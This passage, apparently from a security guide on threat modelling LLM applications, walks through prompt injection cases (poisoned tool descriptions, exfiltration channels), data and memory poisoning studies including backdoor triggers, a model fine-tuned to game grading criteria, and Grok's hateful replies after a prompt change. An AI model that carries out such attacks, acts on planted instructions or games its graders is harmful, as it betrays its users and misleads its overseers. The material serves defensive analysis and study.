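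Invariant Labs recommended pinning, in which the agent's software stores a fingerprint of each approved description. Changing even one character of the description produces a different fingerprint. If the fingerprint is different at the next launch, the software blocks the tool until somebody has read the new version. Pinning would have stopped the demonstration when the description changed. But honest developers also edit their descriptions, and a user who gets a warning every week will soon approve the changes without reading them. The fingerprint also doesn't cover the text the tool returns when the agent calls it, which enters the context too.

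Willison's test would have flagged this setup before the second server was added, because the WhatsApp server already met all three conditions: it held private messages, strangers could write to the user, and it could send messages out. Invariant Labs confirmed the danger in a second experiment, which used no malicious server and put the instruction in an ordinary WhatsApp message. The test would not have detected the edit to the tool description. Pinning would have, but it would not have protected against the incoming message.

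Other parts of the map can go out of date in the same way. In September 2025, researchers at Noma Security reported a leak in Salesforce's Agentforce, where a browser policy limited image requests to trusted domains. One trusted domain had expired, so the researchers registered it and received the data themselves, without any change to the policy.

### What each defense takes for granted

One defense is to label untrusted text, as the recruiting tool might label a CV, and tell the model not to follow instructions inside the label. In 2024, Microsoft researchers tested a family of these techniques, which they called "spotlighting", and reported that the attack success rate fell from more than 50% to below 2%. The method relies on the model respecting the label however the attacker phrases the text. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and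 Google DeepMind, describes attacks adapted to each of 12 published defenses, including spotlighting. The attacks had success rates above 90% against most of them.

Marking also requires the application to identify untrusted text. This is fairly easy for an email, because the mail system can identify senders outside the company. A tool description is harder to mark because the model is supposed to follow at least the part that explains how to call the tool. A label with the instruction "ignore any instructions here" would therefore make the tool useless. A label could limit the description's authority to its own tool, but the model would still have to follow that limit.

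Classifiers depend on a related assumption, that an attack looks different from ordinary text. Willison is "deeply suspicious" of products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until an attack gets through.

Restricting tools and outward channels, as David C advises, assumes instead that the model may follow the wrong instruction. A strict limit on image requests would have stopped EchoLeak whatever the email contained. For the WhatsApp agent, the equivalent might be a list of contacts it can message without further approval. This defense depends on the designers finding every channel and allowing no exceptions that an attacker can exploit. Anthropic's Claude chat, for example, could open only web addresses that the user had typed or its search tool had returned, with an exception for links on pages it had already opened. In July 2026 a researcher, Ayush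 Paul, reported that he had used this exception to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic removed the exception.

A third approach separates planning from reading. One model writes the plan from the user's request, without seeing any outside text. A second model reads the outside text but can't call tools. Ordinary code carries out the plan and passes values between the steps. If the plan is to find Tuesday's email from a supplier, extract the delivery date and add it to the calendar, a malicious email can supply a false date but can't add a step that forwards the mailbox. CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich that uses this approach, also labels each value with its origin, so the code can refuse to send data from a private file to a stranger. On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, CaMeL completed 77% with its security guarantees in place, compared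 with 84% for an undefended system.

Separating planning from reading gives the firmest protection of the three, but it doesn't suit tasks like "Read this email and do what it asks", which can't have a fixed plan because the plan is in the email. The planner's input must also be trustworthy, and it has to include which tools are available. If that information comes from the tools' own descriptions, an edit like the one Invariant Labs made would reach the planner directly, so a team would still need to pin those descriptions.

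### How often injections succeed in late 2026

On October 7, 2026, OpenAI published results from tests of whether GPT-6 Sol keeps to the right source of instructions. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model scored 99.99% against direct injection, where the attacker writes to it in the chat, and 97.13% against indirect injection. If the score is the share of attempts that failed, roughly 1 indirect attempt in 35 succeeded. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported the same pattern for GPT-5.6 in August, with attacks succeeding more often when they came through tools and outside content.

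Anthropic published a lower figure that month, with no successes in 720 indirect injection attempts against Claude Code, its coding agent. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned to run the tests, made ten attempts at each of 72 scenarios. The tests used Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode, where an automatic check replaces most requests for the user's approval. An Anthropic employee wrote that the company should have titled its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison said he would love to believe it but wanted more independent confirmation.

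Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger tried his own attack against Claude Code in auto mode. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that it worked roughly 60 to 80% of the time on a small sample.

Both results can be right. If all 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, at 95% confidence. But the ten attempts at each scenario are not really independent, and counting each of the 72 scenarios only once raises the limit to about 4%. Both limits apply only to attacks similar to those tested. Rehberger designed a new attack for this target, as a capable attacker would.

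The number of attempts also matters. VentureBeat reported figures from February 2026 for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1%. If the attempts had been independent, the 17.8% rate would have risen to 99% within 25 attempts. The much slower rise suggests that attempts succeeded early in some scenarios and never in others. An average success rate is therefore of limited use for judging any one product.

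These numbers can't be used to rank models, because the tests differ in their attacks, tools and safeguards. Anthropic reported in June that its Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an injection benchmark from the testing company Gray Swan. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* uses longer office tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio, and PromptArmor describes it as the only known benchmark on which attacks succeed against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells security assessments and Anthropic sells models, so each published a result that helps its business.

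A team choosing among these figures for its threat model should first consider how many attempts an attacker would get. A stranger can email the same employee every day for months, so if an assistant reads her mail, the success rate after 200 attempts is more relevant than the rate after one.

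## Data sources: poisoned training documents and planted assistant memories

EchoLeak's email took effect when an employee's question brought it into the context. Text can also enter an AI system much earlier, during training, or sit for weeks in a document collection or an assistant's memory. Data poisoning means planting material in any of these places to change how the system behaves. People may no longer remember where the material came from by the time its effect appears.

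### Why 250 documents were enough

Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous body of text, mostly from the public web. They then fine-tune it on smaller data sets so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Since anyone can publish on the web, an attacker might get text into the pretraining data. Researchers had usually assumed that the attacker would need to control a fixed share of that data, such as 0.1%, to poison the model.

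Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They usually used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

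The poisoned documents were meant to create a backdoor, a behavior that appears only after a trigger. Each one started like an ordinary document, continued with the trigger and ended in several hundred random tokens. The trigger was the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, according to Anthropic, which took part in the study. If the attack worked, the model would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

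The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity. A perplexity of 50 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a draw from 50 equally likely ones. They had each model continue 300 ordinary excerpts, with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised it by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

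Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. If an attacker needed to poison 0.1% of the training text, that would take about 7,000 documents of that length for the smallest model and 155,000 for the largest. In the experiment, 250 were enough for both. A threat model that dismisses a few bad documents because the training set is large therefore assumes that dilution protects the model, which it didn't here. A larger training set also gives outsiders more opportunities to add poisoned documents.

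Anthropic points out, however, that getting any text into the training set is harder for an attacker than supplying enough documents, and that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could simply make it longer.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted on a web page would reach a model's training data. They found comments on 3.4% of pages sampled from Common Crawl, a web archive that many developers use. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted into copies of those pages, and 5.5% of the extracted comments passed one developer's published filters. Multiplying these rates gives 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training set. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting.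 They posted nothing on real websites, and other developers' filters may catch more.

### Whether the result extends to serious harm

A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is only a nuisance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the experiment didn't involve stealing data and that the largest model tested was much smaller than the leading ones. Souly and colleagues did test a more serious behavior by fine-tuning a model to comply with harmful requests that came with a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. But the researchers didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the fine-tuning that a commercial model goes through.

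Two 2026 studies of poisoned training documents got different results. In one, Graf and colleagues trained models on comments that favored one brand over another, such as Citroën over Renault. When the comments made up 0.1% of the training tokens, the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, chose the favored brand 19 percentage points more often. Fine-tuning on clean data reduced this increase to 2.6 points. Smaller models kept more of the bias.

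Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a rule that made a coding agent run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. The rule survived clean fine-tuning and worked more often in larger models. They suggest that fine-tuning taught the agent to use its tools without correcting what it had learned about the trigger. The two studies tested different behaviors and used different fine-tuning data, so neither refutes the other. A developer can't assume that later training will remove what a model learned from poisoned documents.

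However, Hu and colleagues needed to poison 0.1% of the training text in their main experiments. In a single run with the less effective of their two triggers, they cut the poison to 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues used but roughly the same amount of text. The command then appeared for about one prompt in 70, down from one in five, even with 32 tries at each prompt. So 250 documents reliably produced gibberish, but there is no comparable result for a harmful action by an agent.

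### Poison that needs clean data

Clean data did little to weaken the poison in Souly and colleagues' experiments. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that clean data can even make a poison work.

Researchers told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They kept only replies that were lists of whole numbers, so the 5,000 examples contained no German. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on these examples, never answered in German. The researchers then mixed in 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for other users. After training on the mixture, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

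A teacher model can pass on a habit like this to a student model through lists of numbers when both start from the same original model, an effect called subliminal learning. But Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in two experiments without a German-speaking teacher, one using old names for birds and the other using images of handwritten digits.

Their explanation is that in the poisoned examples the name Michael and the number task always occur together. Training links the German habit to the task, which is the more prominent of the two, so nothing unusual happens in conversations about other things. The clean examples contain the same task without the habit. That leaves the name as the better predictor. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple statistical model:

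```
L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q*n))
```

L is the share of the habit that appears in conversation when someone mentions the name. There are p poisoned and n clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent training's resistance to linking the habit with the task and with the name, respectively. Clarke and colleagues illustrate the model with a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 76%, while adding unrelated clean data leaves it at 3%. Because the constants are only illustrative, the closeness of 76% to the measured 72% isn't evidence for the model. The model also doesn't explain why a very large number of poisoned examples can work without clean data.

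The same thing happened with a more worrying behavior, an assistant gaming its grading criteria. The team fine-tuned a model on examples of this under a system prompt that told it to care only about the grade. Training on these examples alone barely changed the model's answers to other questions, with 6.7% misaligned under that system prompt, compared with 4.3% before fine-tuning. When four out of five training examples were clean, the rate under that prompt peaked at 15.7%, but it was only 4.5% under an ordinary system prompt.

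The models were small, and the language experiments covered only fine-tuning, on data the researchers had built for the purpose. Still, the pattern could arise without an attacker. A company might train one model on the outputs of several specialized models without noticing that one of them has an undesirable behavior. The other models' outputs would then serve as the clean data.

A team that tests a supplier's data set by itself could therefore be right to approve it and still end up with a backdoor once the data is combined with other data. To detect the backdoor, the team would have to test a model trained on the whole mixture, and test again after adding another data set, even one that everyone agrees is harmless. These tests would work only if the test questions included the trigger or something like it.

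### Companies that asked assistants to remember them

The next case is a commercial attack carried out by real businesses. Microsoft (2026) reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts designed to plant promotional material in assistants' memories. The prompts came from 31 companies, one of them a security vendor, in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services.

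Some web pages and emails offer a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the reader's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asks for a summary and also tells the assistant to remember the company that placed the button as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that instruction, it may retrieve it weeks later, when the user asks for advice on the same subject. Free tools generate the buttons, and their makers advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

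Microsoft's findings are good evidence that dozens of companies tried to plant memories in AI assistants, but weak evidence of harm. Microsoft counted attempts and doesn't report how many people clicked, how many memories changed or whether anyone received worse advice. It says that success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behavior reported earlier. Its report describes an executive who signs a contract worth millions based on poisoned advice, but that example is hypothetical.

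In EchoLeak, an outsider sent the email, and the mail system had a record of it. Here the instruction arrives in the user's own message box, so the application treats it as the user's request. Once the assistant saves it, the entry looks like any other preference. A team could have found this risk by asking who can write to the memory and tracing every data flow into it, including the one from a link on a stranger's website.

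Documents can also plant false memories in assistants. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested whether assistants would save a false memory from a document, retrieve it in a later conversation and act on it. GPT-5.5 saved up to 99.8% of the planted memories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 15 of the 200 that were meant to change an agent's actions. When a separate program managed the memory, all three steps succeeded in 41 to 74% of tests of conversational behavior, depending on the model.

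Microsoft advises users to open the assistant's settings and delete entries they don't recognize, but that may not be enough. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) put a single poisoned tool result into long sequences of tasks and followed it through five memory systems for agents, all of which were vulnerable. The agents sometimes acted on the planted instruction and then saved a record of what they had done. This created new entries with the same content, which would have remained if the original entry had been deleted. With the simplest version of the attack, agents retrieved these later entries in 18 to 40% of the sessions in which they retrieved any poisoned material.

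Dilution weakened this attack, unlike in pretraining. When the researchers first filled the memories with about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation, the attack affected fewer later tasks in every system, and none in one of them, because the planted entry had to compete with more entries for a place in the context. But users can't rely on this, because when they ask about tax software, a planted entry on that subject may have few competitors.

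*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds a conflict between usefulness and security. Saving and retrieving memories freely helps an agent with long tasks, but it also gives planted entries more chances to be saved and retrieved.

### A false page in a search result

An attacker may be able to influence retrieval with an ordinary web page, without a hidden instruction or a planted memory. In February 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published an article on his own website about which technology journalists are best at eating hot dogs, including results from a contest in South Dakota. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he explains that he was testing a tip that a single blog post could change what AI tools tell people. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini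 repeated his claims and that the work took about 20 minutes.

Hardly anyone else had written about the subject, so Germain's page had little competition. The size of the web gave no protection, because in retrieval the planted text only has to outrank documents that answer the same question. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an experiment, PoisonedRAG, in which five planted documents per question gave an attacker a success rate above 90%.

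### Four points of entry compared

Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, argue that "poisoning" is too broad a term by itself, because the consequences depend on what is poisoned. The table compares the four targets covered here.

| Point of entry | Who can write there | When the effect appears | Who can see the planted material | How to remove it |
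|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Anyone whose public text the developer collects and keeps | After the model's release, perhaps only with a trigger | The developer, by searching the training text; customers usually can't | Retrain without it; further clean training may only weaken it |
| Fine-tuning | Employees, contractors, data suppliers and any model whose outputs the team uses | After the next training run, perhaps only in combination with other data | The team that assembles the data set | Go back to the earlier model and train again without it |
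| Retrieval | Anyone who can publish, edit or send a document that the system searches | At the next request that retrieves it | The team that runs the search, and users if the answer links to its sources | Delete or block the document and any stored copies |
| Memory | The user, the assistant and anyone whose text the assistant reads | In later conversations, possibly weeks afterwards | The user, if the product displays saved memories | Delete the entry and every later entry that came from it |

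A company that rents its model can directly control only the retrieval and memory data, plus the fine-tuning data if it fine-tunes the model. It can ask its supplier about the pretraining data but can rarely check the answers.

### Questions to ask about each source

The cases suggest five questions for every data source on the diagram:

1. Who can write to it, including through a link, a comment or another model?
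2. What does the system assume about material from it?
3. What will the system combine it with?
4. Who would notice a bad item, and how soon?
5. Can the team trace one item to its origin and withdraw it, along with everything that came from it?

Suppose the recruiting tool gains a memory of each recruiter's preferences. Recruiters write to this memory, but applicants could too, because the tool also reads CVs. An applicant's CV could include a sentence that the tool saves as the recruiter's preference for graduates of a certain college. The system treats every saved preference as the recruiter's own and uses it when scoring other people's CVs, so one applicant's sentence could affect hundreds of scores. The recruiter probably wouldn't notice, because the scores would look plausible.

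The fifth question is the hardest to answer well. The tool could store each memory with a list of everything in the context at the time. If the CV turned out to be malicious, the team could delete every entry that listed it, then every entry that listed one of the deleted entries. This would delete the copies that Yang and colleagues observed, but also any innocent preferences the tool saved while the bad entry was in the context. For a tool that scores job applicants, losing some preferences seems acceptable.

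Asking the second question about training data reveals the assumption that a large training set dilutes a small amount of poisoned data, and asking the third reveals the problem that Clarke and colleagues found. Test questions need the same scrutiny, because a model that has seen them in training may score higher than its ability warrants.

### What provenance records and screening can establish

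In May 2025, US security agencies and their partners issued guidance on protecting AI data (available from IC3, the FBI's internet crime center). Its recommendations include tracking where data came from and using digital signatures. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025), the guidance also advises authenticating the source of outside data sets, screening them for malicious and inaccurate material, and requiring vendors to verify what they supply.

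A provenance record gives an item's source, collection date and later history. With a signature or fingerprint, it can also show that the item hasn't changed, which stops some real attacks. For example, some public data sets are lists of web addresses, so anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can change what later users download. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites an estimate that poisoning 0.01% of one such data set, LAION-400M, would cost about $60. A fingerprint of the original file would reveal the switch.

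But an item can be poisoned even when the record of its source is accurate. Germain's page did come from his website. If a stranger leaves a comment under a newspaper article, a record for the whole page will name the newspaper as the source. Graf and colleagues found the same weakness in the filters they tested, because those filters judge each page as a whole. They propose treating comments separately from the article and giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in. In the memory case, a record that said "from the user" would be misleading because a link had filled in the message, and the assistant would need to record that.

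Records are more useful after something has gone wrong. If a supplier turns out to be unreliable, a team with good records can find everything the supplier provided and delete those documents from a search index the same day. If the team has already trained models on them, it can use the records to identify which models to distrust, but it still has to retrain them.

Screening means examining the material itself, and it works best when the poison looks odd. Some developers have a model rewrite web pages to improve their training text. Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish-style poison but kept about two-thirds of the planted opinions. Hu and colleagues wrote their poison as ordinary technical prose, which left little for a filter to detect. No reader could have found the German in Clarke and colleagues' number lists.

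If a small number of poisoned documents is enough for an attack, a filter also has to catch almost all of them. Suppose 5,000 of an attacker's documents reach the filter. If it removes 95% of them, 250 remain, which was enough for the attack to work in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Removing 98% would leave 100, which was too few. These thresholds apply only to their gibberish backdoor, but as with prompt injection, a catch rate means little without an estimate of how much an attacker can submit.

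Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing whatever marks the source of the data, such as a distinctive template or a tag naming the model that wrote it, before mixing data from different sources. They haven't tested this on real training data, but in their German experiment, removing the names from all the examples eliminated the effect in every setting they tried. A team that does this should still keep provenance records, but in a separate file that the model won't train on.

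Hu and colleagues conclude that checking an agent's actions before they run is the more practical defense, because nobody can guarantee clean data. That is sound advice for malicious commands, but it doesn't help the user whose assistant recommends a company because of a button she clicked in March, since the assistant takes no action that a permission check could stop. She would need to see, next to the recommendation, which saved memory the assistant used and where it came from.

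## Prompt template changes: Grok in July 2025 and Claude Code in April 2026

Most of the harmful text in the earlier cases came from outsiders, but an operator's own instructions can also do damage. The application includes them in every context, so one changed line reaches every user at once. In July 2025 xAI accidentally added old lines to the instructions of Grok, its chatbot on X, and for 16 hours Grok echoed extremist posts and praised Hitler. In April 2026 Anthropic told Claude Code to write shorter responses, and the agent became slightly worse at programming. No attacker caused either failure, although people on X soon took advantage of Grok's.

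### The unauthorized edit of May 2025

Grok replies when someone tags it in a post. At about 3:15 AM Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone changed its prompt without authorization. Grok then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim with little evidence, in conversations about unrelated subjects such as business software. According to xAI's statement, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, the edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and whoever made it bypassed the usual review. xAI didn't name the person or explain how they did it. In STRIDE's terms this was tampering, apparently by an insider, so it counts as an attack.

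xAI promised three controls. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could check every change. It would add checks so that employees couldn't edit the prompt without review. A team would also watch for bad answers around the clock, in case automated systems missed them. Less than eight weeks later, Grok failed again.

### Sixteen hours in July

xAI's *Groks instructies* (2025), a repost of the company's full explanation, puts the start at about 11 PM Pacific time on Monday, July 7. An update to code "upstream" of the bot caused the software to append a set of deprecated instructions that nobody meant to use. Employees noticed bad replies the next morning and disabled the bot at about 3:13 PM.

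The change went live when it was already morning in Poland, and users there noticed it first. *MechaHitler*, a video by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes Grok answering their questions about a politician with obscene abuse, a day after it had answered such questions neutrally. At around 8 AM Pacific time, a troll account with a Jewish-sounding name celebrated the deaths of children in the Texas floods. When someone tagged Grok, it made antisemitic remarks about the surname, and other users began competing to provoke worse replies. By the end of the day, Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler", a name from a video game (NPR, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025).

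The monitoring team evidently missed the replies during the first hours. Even if employees noticed them only at the end of the morning, they left the bot running for another three hours. 80,000 Hours says they still didn't know about the code change when they switched it off.

### How the old lines gave users' posts more influence

The appended text had 11 lines, and most of them would pass an ordinary review. They told Grok to avoid stating the obvious, to leave out links, to reply in the language of the post and to make clear when it was guessing. xAI looked for the harmful ones by ablation, which means removing one element at a time, such as a line of a prompt, to measure its effect. It identified three:

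- Speak bluntly, even if that upsets "people who are politically correct".
- Answer each post in a way that mirrors its "tone, context and language".
- Reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and don't repeat what the post already contains.

When a user tags Grok in a thread, the context includes both the system prompt and strangers' posts. Under the second line, Grok had to reflect the tone of those posts as well as respond to them, even when the tone was hateful. The first line weakened one reason to hold back, and the third favored an engaging reply over a refusal. xAI says the three lines caused Grok to reinforce whatever leanings users had already shown in a thread, including hate speech. Grok's reply then became part of the thread, which presumably gave its next reply a worse example to follow.

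This differs slightly from prompt injection because the operator's own prompt told Grok to match the tone of strangers' posts, whereas EchoLeak's email had no authority to instruct Copilot. A data flow diagram would have shown the posts following the same arrow before and after the update. The update changed only the policy at the boundary, through a sentence about tone that doesn't mention trust or permissions. If a threat model stated that Grok responds to posts without imitating them, that statement could have become false between Monday afternoon and midnight.

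A team could have found the risk by checking exactly what text the model received and which code could add to it. Reading the prompt file wouldn't have shown this, because the old lines came from outside that file.

### Doubts about xAI's account

Grok had begun to change before the lines were appended on Monday night, so they can't explain what happened over the weekend. On Friday, July 4, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI also updated Grok's public instructions that weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". *No Grok No*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes big differences in Grok's answers that then "got worse".

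Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* reports that Solomon Messing, who studies social media at New York University and used to work at Twitter, thought a change in training was more likely than a system prompt to have caused the episode. He said this before xAI had released its findings, when the only known candidate in the prompt was the public line about political incorrectness. That line is much milder than the appended ones, so his doubt about the prompt carries less weight now.

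80,000 Hours suggests two other contributors. It sees decent evidence that xAI had quietly switched the bot to a new reasoning model over the weekend, days before launching Grok 4. It also suspects that Grok searched X while composing its replies and found its own viral posts. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI later confirmed a similar effect in Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, the model searched the internet and found the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI responded by changing the prompt again.

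The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* dismisses the explanation as "a flimsy excuse", pointing out that Musk wanted a politically incorrect chatbot and that the revised prompt still encourages politically incorrect claims if Grok can substantiate them. These points are better evidence of what the company wanted than of what happened on Monday night. The revised prompt also tells Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media and X users are biased, which is nearly the opposite of telling it to reflect their tone.

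xAI's ablation is useful evidence, but it doesn't settle all of this. If the behavior stopped when engineers removed the three lines, then the lines contributed to it with that model, that prompt and those threads. They might have done much less with an older model or without the weekend's edits. xAI also published no figures, such as how many threads it replayed or how often Grok still misbehaved without the lines. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) notes that some Nazi references came unprompted, which fits the echo explanation less well.

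xAI says no other service using a Grok model was affected, which suggests the cause was specific to the bot. But the bot was also the service that strangers could draw into their threads. The old prompt lines were probably the trigger, but xAI has not shown that the problem was independent of the underlying language model, as it also claims.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In early March 2026 Anthropic began investigating complaints that Claude Code had become worse. Its findings, published on April 23 as *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, trace the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. Developers who called the models directly were unaffected.

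The first concerned reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model thinks. In February Anthropic had set the default to high for Opus 4.6, and the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default to medium. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks, but Anthropic misjudged which of the two its users cared about more. Users could raise the setting themselves, and Anthropic added notices to remind them, but most kept the default. Anthropic restored high effort on April 7.

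The second change, which Anthropic introduced on March 26, contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the context, so the model can see why it made each edit. The servers also temporarily store recently processed input in a cache, which makes the next request cheaper. After an hour's break the cache has usually expired, so resuming a long session is slow and expensive. The change was meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned from such a break, but it cleared the reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session.

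The model kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its actions. Users noticed that it forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Requests also cost more because the cache no longer matched the shortened context, and Anthropic believes this is why some people reached their usage limits early.

The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and employees' use of the product. It appeared only after a long break, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to confirm the cause and fixed the bug on April 10.

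The third change was a line in the system prompt. Opus 4.7 writes more than its predecessor, so Anthropic told it to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic tested the line internally for several weeks and found no regressions (behavior that was acceptable before a change but not after). It released the line with the model on April 16.

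During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the length limit on April 20.

Anthropic doesn't identify the evaluation or say how many others showed no drop. If engineers run enough evaluations, at least one score is likely to drop by chance, and confirming a drop this small takes many test cases. Chance is a less likely explanation here because the drop appeared in two models. Anthropic also says the limit did harm "in combination with other prompt changes", so the figure may not apply to the same line in a different prompt. It offers no tested explanation, but notes that writing more makes Opus 4.7 smarter on hard problems. What the model writes between tool calls stays in the context, so it may help with the next step.

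The timing of the three changes was also confusing. The lower effort setting and the bug were both active from March 26 to April 7. None of the three changes was active between April 10 and April 16, when the length limit took effect. A regular user might have seen Claude Code get worse twice, recover and get worse again. Anthropic says it had trouble telling the early complaints from normal variation in feedback.

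InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's independent audit of 6,852 session files. She found that the agent was reasoning less and had shifted from researching first to editing first. Her findings fit Anthropic's account, though her data can't show how much each change contributed.

InfoQ also reports a Reddit user's claim that other instructions to be brief remained in the prompt after April 20. The user wrote a script to counteract five bad habits, including skipped checks, and saw better output. InfoQ treats this as confirming Anthropic's diagnosis, but the evidence is weak because one person judged the results and the script addressed several habits at once.

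### When lower quality becomes a security matter

The lines appended to Grok's prompt gave strangers more control over what the bot posted, which would have been a security problem even if every reply had been well written. The changes to Claude Code made the agent less capable but gave outsiders no new influence over it. How much the reduced capability matters for security depends on what people rely on the agent to do.

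A programmer who reads each edit can correct careless ones. But one commenter quoted by InfoQ warned that in automated pipelines, where one program passes work to the next, a drop in quality is "silent until 3 tasks downstream".

Suppose a company has an agent check every code change for SQL injection, accepts whatever passes, and lists the agent in its threat model as the defense against that threat. If a new line in the supplier's prompt makes the agent miss more flaws, the defense gets weaker even though the company hasn't changed its code or its threat model. The company should identify which of its defenses depend on the agent still performing as well as it did when tested.

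### What a reviewer can't see in the wording

A reviewer usually sees a prompt edit as a few added or deleted lines. Anthropic's length limit was clear and polite, and it allowed exceptions. Grok's line about tone reads like advice on good manners. A reviewer can catch an instruction that is plainly wrong, as the one in May seems to have been, but a line's effect also depends on the rest of the prompt, the model and what users send.

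This could easily happen with the recruiting tool. If recruiters found its summaries cold, someone might add a line to the prompt asking the model to use applicants' own words to describe them. An applicant who calls himself "the strongest engineer of his generation" would then have more influence over the summary, and perhaps over the score.

Even ablation can mislead when lines in the prompt interact. Suppose either of two lines is enough to make the model too brief. If a tester removes only one, the other keeps responses short, so both appear harmless. If the problem instead requires both lines, removing either one fixes it, so each appears to be the sole cause. Removing Grok's 11 appended lines one at a time takes 12 configurations, including the full set, while testing every combination would take 2¹¹, or 2,048. That is impractical for every edit, but a team can at least test lines together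 when they concern the same behavior, such as length or tone.

The effect of a prompt change also depends on the model. Anthropic wrote the length limit to address Opus 4.7's behavior but also added it to the prompts for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic now applies such changes only to the intended model.

Live input is the hardest of these to test because the combination of prompt and input that causes harm may be rare. Testing the line about tone on most posts on X would have revealed no problem. Grok was also inconsistent, so a tester who saw only an admission of error might have passed it. CBS News reported that Grok repeatedly admitted it was wrong about the supposed author of the post on the floods and then resumed making antisemitic comments, sometimes in the same conversation.

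xAI says it tests Grok's prompt "against the distribution of personas on X" before releasing changes, which sounds like a suitable test. It doesn't say whether anyone ran that test after the code update on July 7.

### General advice that made applications worse

A small experiment shows that even well-meant prompt edits can have unpredictable effects. *When "Better" Prompts Hurt* (Commey, 2026) replaced task-specific prompts with a generic "improved" template. In the January version of the study, Llama 3 8B, a small open model, got these results on 50 test cases.

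| Task | Test cases | Change in pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting data in a fixed format | 20 | From 100% to 90% |
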